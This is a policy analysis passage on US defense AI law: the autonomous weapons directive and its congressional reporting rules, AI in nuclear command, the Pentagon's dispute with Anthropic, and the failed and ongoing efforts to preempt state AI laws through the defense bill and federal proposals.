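Weapons covered by the directive must pass realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. They must also stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or ask an operator for more input. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the Pentagon must test it again.

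Senior officials also review these weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

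For years, outsiders learned little about how the Pentagon used this process. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023), the department had not confirmed whether any system had gone through review since the January 2023 update. Congress responded by adding a new reporting requirement in each act. *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) covers changes to the directive, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* covers individual weapons, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* covers waivers.

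| Act and section | What the Pentagon must tell the congressional defense committees | When | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, section 251 | What it changed in the directive, and why | Within 30 days after the change | None |
| FY2025, section 1066 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, rejected, excused from review or is still reviewing | Yearly, starting by December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2029 |
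| FY2026, section 1061 | The reason for a waiver, the weapon or technology it covers and how long it should last | Within 30 days after issuing the waiver | None |

The yearly reports should be the most informative, because a list of rejected weapons would show whether the review ever blocks any. Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the reports. The reports must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the Pentagon does not have to publish them. In March 2026, almost three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing autonomous weapons or already had them.

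Basumallik and colleagues identify a gap in the rules on waivers. The Pentagon must give a waiver's "anticipated duration" when it first notifies Congress, but section 1061 does not expressly require another notice if officials extend it. If the deputy secretary waived review of a drone for six months in March 2027, then extended the waiver for two years, the committees would hear about the original waiver by April and see it in that year's report. Later reports cover only the period since the previous one, so they might not list the drone even though it was still operating without senior review. The Pentagon could treat each extension as a new waiver and report it, but Congress would do better to require this explicitly.

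A smaller weakness of section 251 is that it mentions only Directive 3000.09, while sections 1066 and 1061 also apply to any successor. If the Pentagon replaced the directive with a policy under another number, officials could argue that they did not have to give a briefing on later changes.

### AI and nuclear weapons

The first half of *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is a "sense of Congress", as its title says. It gives the opinion that AI could help with tasks such as early warning but needs particular care. The second half, which the title doesn't cover, states that it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

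The title does not cancel the policy statement, which Congress enacted with the rest of the act. But the statement uses "should", assigns no task to any official, and sets no deadline, reporting requirement or penalty. Its force is mostly political. Members of Congress can cite it against a Pentagon plan, and a court or government lawyer might consult it when interpreting an unclear provision elsewhere. It would be a weak basis for trying to stop a particular system.

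### The Anthropic dispute and the order to rewrite the directive

Directive 3000.09 became much better known in early 2026 because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In January Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

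The directive mattered because it lets the Pentagon field fully autonomous weapons that pass review, a use that Anthropic's terms forbade. A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" therefore could not rely on the directive to keep its model out of such a weapon. People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls on the Pentagon to address this by updating its definitions.

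In June Trump sided with the government in NSPM-11, which also ordered faster purchasing of AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to warn against a rushed revision. His main concern was the safety of US forces and their access to foreign bases. He argued that if a badly tested weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary could therefore have a reason to trick such a weapon into causing an accident. He asked how the new directive would prevent this, and whether the military group developing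 autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

No updated directive seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. If Hegseth made the change on time, he had to brief Congress by October 3, but he may have done so in private.

The Pentagon has continued to build an organization for using these weapons. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation for the command, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

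### Whether to put the rules into law

The House and Senate armed services committees both addressed the directive in their FY2027 texts. The House version would let the department write the rules and give it a year to update its policy. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the requirements would extend to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. This would be a significant change because Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so a tool that suggests targets but fires nothing can fall outside it. The House text would also require procedures for identifying the person responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

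The Senate committee's text is much more detailed. It would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons select targets, and track failures and near misses. Liang notes that the committee gave an important testing role to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The text would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a far firmer rule than the one in section 1638. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

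In its text, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. Senator Adam Schiff proposed design and safety requirements in a separate bill, *S. 4697* (2026).

Statutory limits would have a clear advantage because a secretary could not remove them alone. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to rewrite the current policy, and section 251 entitles Congress to an explanation only afterward. Statutory limits would also have changed the argument with Anthropic. "Any lawful use" would have excluded whatever uses the statute prohibited, so the company would have had less need to impose its own restriction.

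Supporters of leaving the rules to the Pentagon can point out that the technology changes quickly and that military situations vary widely. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and operation. In another paper that year, it argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

The military wants autonomous weapons partly because they could keep working when an enemy jams communications, but an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot intervene. The Senate's requirement for human intervention, if officials read it strictly, could therefore rule out using the weapons when communications are jammed. The current directive, under which a weapon can break off an attack by itself, is more flexible.

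Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could put all or part of the directive into law, keep some power to waive it, and have the rules expire after one or two years so that legislators must revisit them. The review process seems the safest part to make law, because a rule about which officials must approve a weapon will not go out of date as quickly as a list of design features. Congress would still have to decide whether the deputy secretary could waive that review, a question the Senate committee's text does not directly address.

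## The 2025 attempt to override state AI laws through the defense bill

The AI provisions in the FY2026 act mostly apply to the Pentagon, its contractors and the intelligence agencies. In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add a much broader one that would have stopped states from regulating AI or limited how they could do it. Overriding state law with federal law is called "preemption". Supporters often proposed it as a moratorium, which would ban states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years.

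### The Senate vote of July 2025

Earlier that year, Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Its sponsors later cut the moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted certain federal broadband grants, according to Lima-Strong's *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI* (2025).

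The Senate was handling the tax bill under special rules that require only a simple majority but limit every provision to spending or revenue. Linking the measure to broadband funding helped it satisfy that limit. Neenan (2025), in *Scalise*, explains that the measure would have made $500 million available for AI development through a broadband program, but denied it to states that regulated AI companies heavily. Democrats thought the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the program's existing $42.45 billion.

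On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the measure would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

The margin overstates the opposition. Republican Senator Ted Cruz had led the measure and had allies, yet only one senator voted to keep it, so some supporters must have abandoned it because they expected it to fail. The vote was still a bad sign for the next attempt, because Republicans could not agree on a moratorium even in a tax bill they could pass without Democratic votes.

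### The defense bill attempt, November to December 2025

The House and Senate each passed a version of the FY2026 defense bill without a preemption measure. On November 17, while negotiators were working on the compromise, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking at adding one. The same day, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called it "a poison pill," meaning a provision that would lose the bill the votes it needed.

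Trump backed the idea on November 18, writing on social media that the country must have one federal standard or China would "easily catch us". He told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the campaign with Scalise. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

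The White House also had a draft executive order against state AI laws. Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to hold it back while they tried to pass a measure in Congress.

On November 20, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their fellow Democrats to vote against the defense bill if it contained a moratorium on state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders the next day to oppose the moratorium (California Attorney General, 2025), and about 80 House Democrats signed a November 26 letter against it (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties also sent a letter, according to Particle.news' *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push*. More than 290 state lawmakers sent one too, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation,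 an advocacy group that opposed the measure.

On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that supporters were looking elsewhere. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had reportedly said that the measure had lost momentum and did not have enough support (Adams, 2025, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*). Some House members were still worried, and on December 3 they wrote to party leaders that a moratorium in the defense bill or any other unrelated bill would wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-enabled harassment (Office of Rep. Ross, 2025). The final text, which the committees released within a week of Scalise's statement, did not include the measure.

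### What is known of the wording

No text of the measure seems to have become public. In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that nobody had released even an outline of its scope or length (MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*). Two days after Scalise's announcement, Neenan wrote that it was still unclear what the text would have been.

Reports differ partly because several drafts circulated. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) describes ideas ranging from language that mirrored California's new law on advanced AI to limited preemption, all of which could still change. Insurance Journal reports that some proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. S&P Global (2025) instead connects the defense bill with a moratorium and cites an estimate of the savings from a ten-year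 moratorium.

The accounts also differ on whether the proposal would have affected existing state laws. Quinlan describes a ban on enforcement, which would have suspended laws that states had already passed. The Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* describes a temporary bar on new state laws, which would have left existing ones in force.

Neither chamber voted on any version of the November measure, so Congress did not reject a ten-year ban or a federal AI standard when it passed the defense bill. The ten-year figure probably comes from the first version of the earlier moratorium.

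### Why it failed

The defense bill normally needs votes from both parties, since most bills require 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans had 53 seats, so a measure that drove away Democrats would have put the whole bill at risk, including military pay and weapons programs. Axios reported that the leaders of both armed services committees were wary of adding preemption, with good reason given Markey and Warren's letter.

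Republicans were split too. Senator Josh Hawley called the measure "a terrible provision" in a post that the law firm Fisher Phillips quotes. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had defended the right of states to regulate. But Sanders seems to have become more cautious. When the Daily Signal, where Adams works, asked about the measure's return, Sanders's office replied only that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration.

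Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that preemption failed because supporters twice asked Congress to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard, causing an uproar both times. This explains the July vote well but the November attempt less completely, since some of the November drafts did contain federal standards. However, supporters had only a few weeks and no public text, so they could hardly persuade skeptics that those standards were good enough. As late as December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the White House was still trying to find something that worked and preserved states' rights.

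### The COINS and GAIN AI Acts

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law as part of the same bill, restricts American investment in AI, semiconductors and other sensitive technologies with links to China and other "countries of concern". It regulates private investors and gives most of the work to the Treasury Department, so preemption's weak connection to defense does not fully explain why it failed.

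President Biden had ordered controls of this kind in 2023. The Treasury's rules under his order forbid some investments and require investors to report others, depending partly on how much computing power a developer uses to train an AI system. Kraus explains that the COINS Act gives the Treasury clear authority to change these rules. The act also authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times the annual amount the department requested in early 2024 to set up its review program.

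Negotiators, however, left out another measure on China, the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), MeriTalk reported when the text came out. The act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate had included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but the White House reportedly resisted it.

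Inclusion in one chamber's bill therefore did not guarantee that a provision would become law. The GAIN AI Act was included in one but probably failed because the administration did not want it. Preemption had the administration's support but not enough support in Congress. The COINS Act had an easier path because it built on controls that Biden had introduced and Trump's Treasury had kept in force.

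### The arguments over preemption

Supporters' most practical complaint is the cost of complying with different state laws. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills and 38 states adopted around 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed preemption. A company that sells one product nationwide has to check every new law and may design the product for the strictest state. S&P Global reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

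That estimate comes from a trade group with an interest in the result, and it assumes a longer pause than many later proposals did. The number of state laws can also overstate the burden on developers. When state attorneys general opposed the first moratorium, they listed laws on election deepfakes, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. These laws would rarely require a developer to redesign a language model. The argument is stronger where several states regulate the same thing, such as how developers test advanced models for catastrophic risks. The industry did concentrate its lobbying on California and New York.

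Supporters also argue that state rules slow American companies down while China catches up. Bonta replied that California regulates technology and is still home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. But California passed its law on advanced AI only in September 2025, after most of those companies had become successful, which weakens his argument. The House Democrats offered better evidence in their letter, noting that Anthropic endorsed that law and that OpenAI and Meta responded favorably. Still, companies that can accept one state's law may struggle to comply with dozens of them.

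Opponents worry most that nothing would replace the state laws. If Congress blocked them and passed no rules of its own, a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot could lose any protection their state had provided. Supporters can answer that some drafts contained federal standards, and that general laws against fraud or discrimination could stay in force. Whether this is a good answer depends on the wording, since a broad ban might also stop a state from applying its general consumer law to an AI company.

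States can also act sooner than Congress. Utah passed a law in 2024 that requires certain companies to disclose their use of generative AI, and amended it the next year to deal with mental health chatbots. But acting quickly can produce bad laws, and supporters of preemption can cite Colorado, which passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Opponents can cite Colorado too, because it changed its own law within two years, while a mistake in a federal law would bind every state until Congress fixed it.

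Bonta proposed a compromise in which a federal law would be "a floor, not a ceiling". Congress would set minimum rules and states could add stricter ones. This would help people in states that have no AI laws, but companies would still face the differing state requirements that supporters of preemption want to end.

The House Democrats also objected to the use of the defense bill, because it bypassed the regular committees and public debate. Members of both parties use the bill this way. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin filed amendments to the FY2027 bill on explicit deepfakes and online child sexual abuse material. The objection was much stronger in November 2025, because opponents had no text to criticize, whereas a senator who files an amendment gives them one.

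### The executive order and its effects

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which Republican leaders had asked him to delay, on December 11, 2025, a week before he signed the FY2026 defense act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directs the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks. Neenan put the total left over at $21 billion. The Senate had rejected a measure with similar financial pressure five months earlier.

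An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that the president lacks the authority to remove state AI laws on his own.

Lawsuits can still pressure a state before any court rules. Colorado rewrote its AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have contributed to the change, but the state had already amended the law and had its own reasons to reconsider it.

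On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By late November, no court ruling had resulted from this theory or from the task force's work.

### Attempts at a federal law in 2026

A statute would settle much of this doubt. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to limit the states' power over AI. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the framework gave priorities more than a plan.

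By June the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had opposed the 2025 moratorium. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration would support her bills on children's online safety and deepfakes in return for preemption of some state AI laws. Republican leaders had reportedly considered a similar combination for the 2025 defense bill, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). The talks soon ran into trouble because child safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and White House officials disagreed about how many to override.

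Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a different proposal on June 4. Trahan had signed the House Democrats' letter against a moratorium the previous November. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but would not affect laws on how people use or deploy those models.

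According to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Federal rules would also replace the advanced AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

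The draft thus partly answered the objection that nothing would replace the state laws. Critics still thought the federal framework was not worth the loss of those laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

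Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas of openness about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for people and companies that use AI. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. This is close to what Bonta had requested a year earlier. Her proposal leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to judge when, for example, one law requires more frequent audits and another requires more thorough ones.

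No attempt to put preemption into the FY2027 defense bill seems to have become public by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the past year's main efforts mentions none. That is fairly weak evidence, because Congress had yet to finish the bill, and the 2025 attempt became public only in mid-November and its text was never made public. Republicans also have a reason to hurry, since Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). But a measure added in December would need Democratic votes in the Senate, as the last one did.
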